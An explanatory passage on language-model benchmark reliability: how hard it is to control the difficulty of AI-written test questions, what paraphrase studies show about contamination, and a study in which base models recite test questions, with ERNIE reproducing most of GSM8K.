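AI can write new questions cheaply, but their difficulty is hard to control. The questions in *YourBench* were harder than the originals, while *SHELF* (2026) describes AI-written versions of two reading tests that were easier than the originals. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the agreement between the new and original tests depended on which AI wrote the questions. With one AI, the rank correlation was 0.92. Another wrote overly easy questions, and the correlation between accuracies was only 0.28. YourBench's perfect ranking holds only for averages over the eight subjects; for single subjects, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.38.

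Rewording the old questions keeps their difficulty almost the same, so a drop in accuracy would be clearer evidence of memorized wording. *MathConstruct* (2025) found almost no drop when an AI reworded its olympiad problems. One of 12 models lost 4.0 ± 3.6 points, which is not significant after correcting for the number of models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased six tests. More models tended to do worse on paraphrases of older tests, but the trend was not significant. A model that has memorized a problem may still answer it correctly after rewording, so these results don't rule out contamination.

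### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for contamination without creating a new test. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing. Some then wrote out other test questions with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test this way, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

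The paper then counted every recited question as wrong, which lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last among the four models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that inflated scores need not change a ranking, and the reversal here depends on this severe scoring rule. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the rule limited it to at most 19.9%, the share of questions ERNIE had not recited. ERNIE answered about 86% of those questions correctly. It may have memorized some of them too, so its accuracy on new problems could be lower than 86%, but nothing suggests that it is anywhere near 17%.

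A fresh reproduction would give a better estimate, as long as it stays out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k private and promised to publish it by June 2025, so models trained since its release may have seen those problems too.
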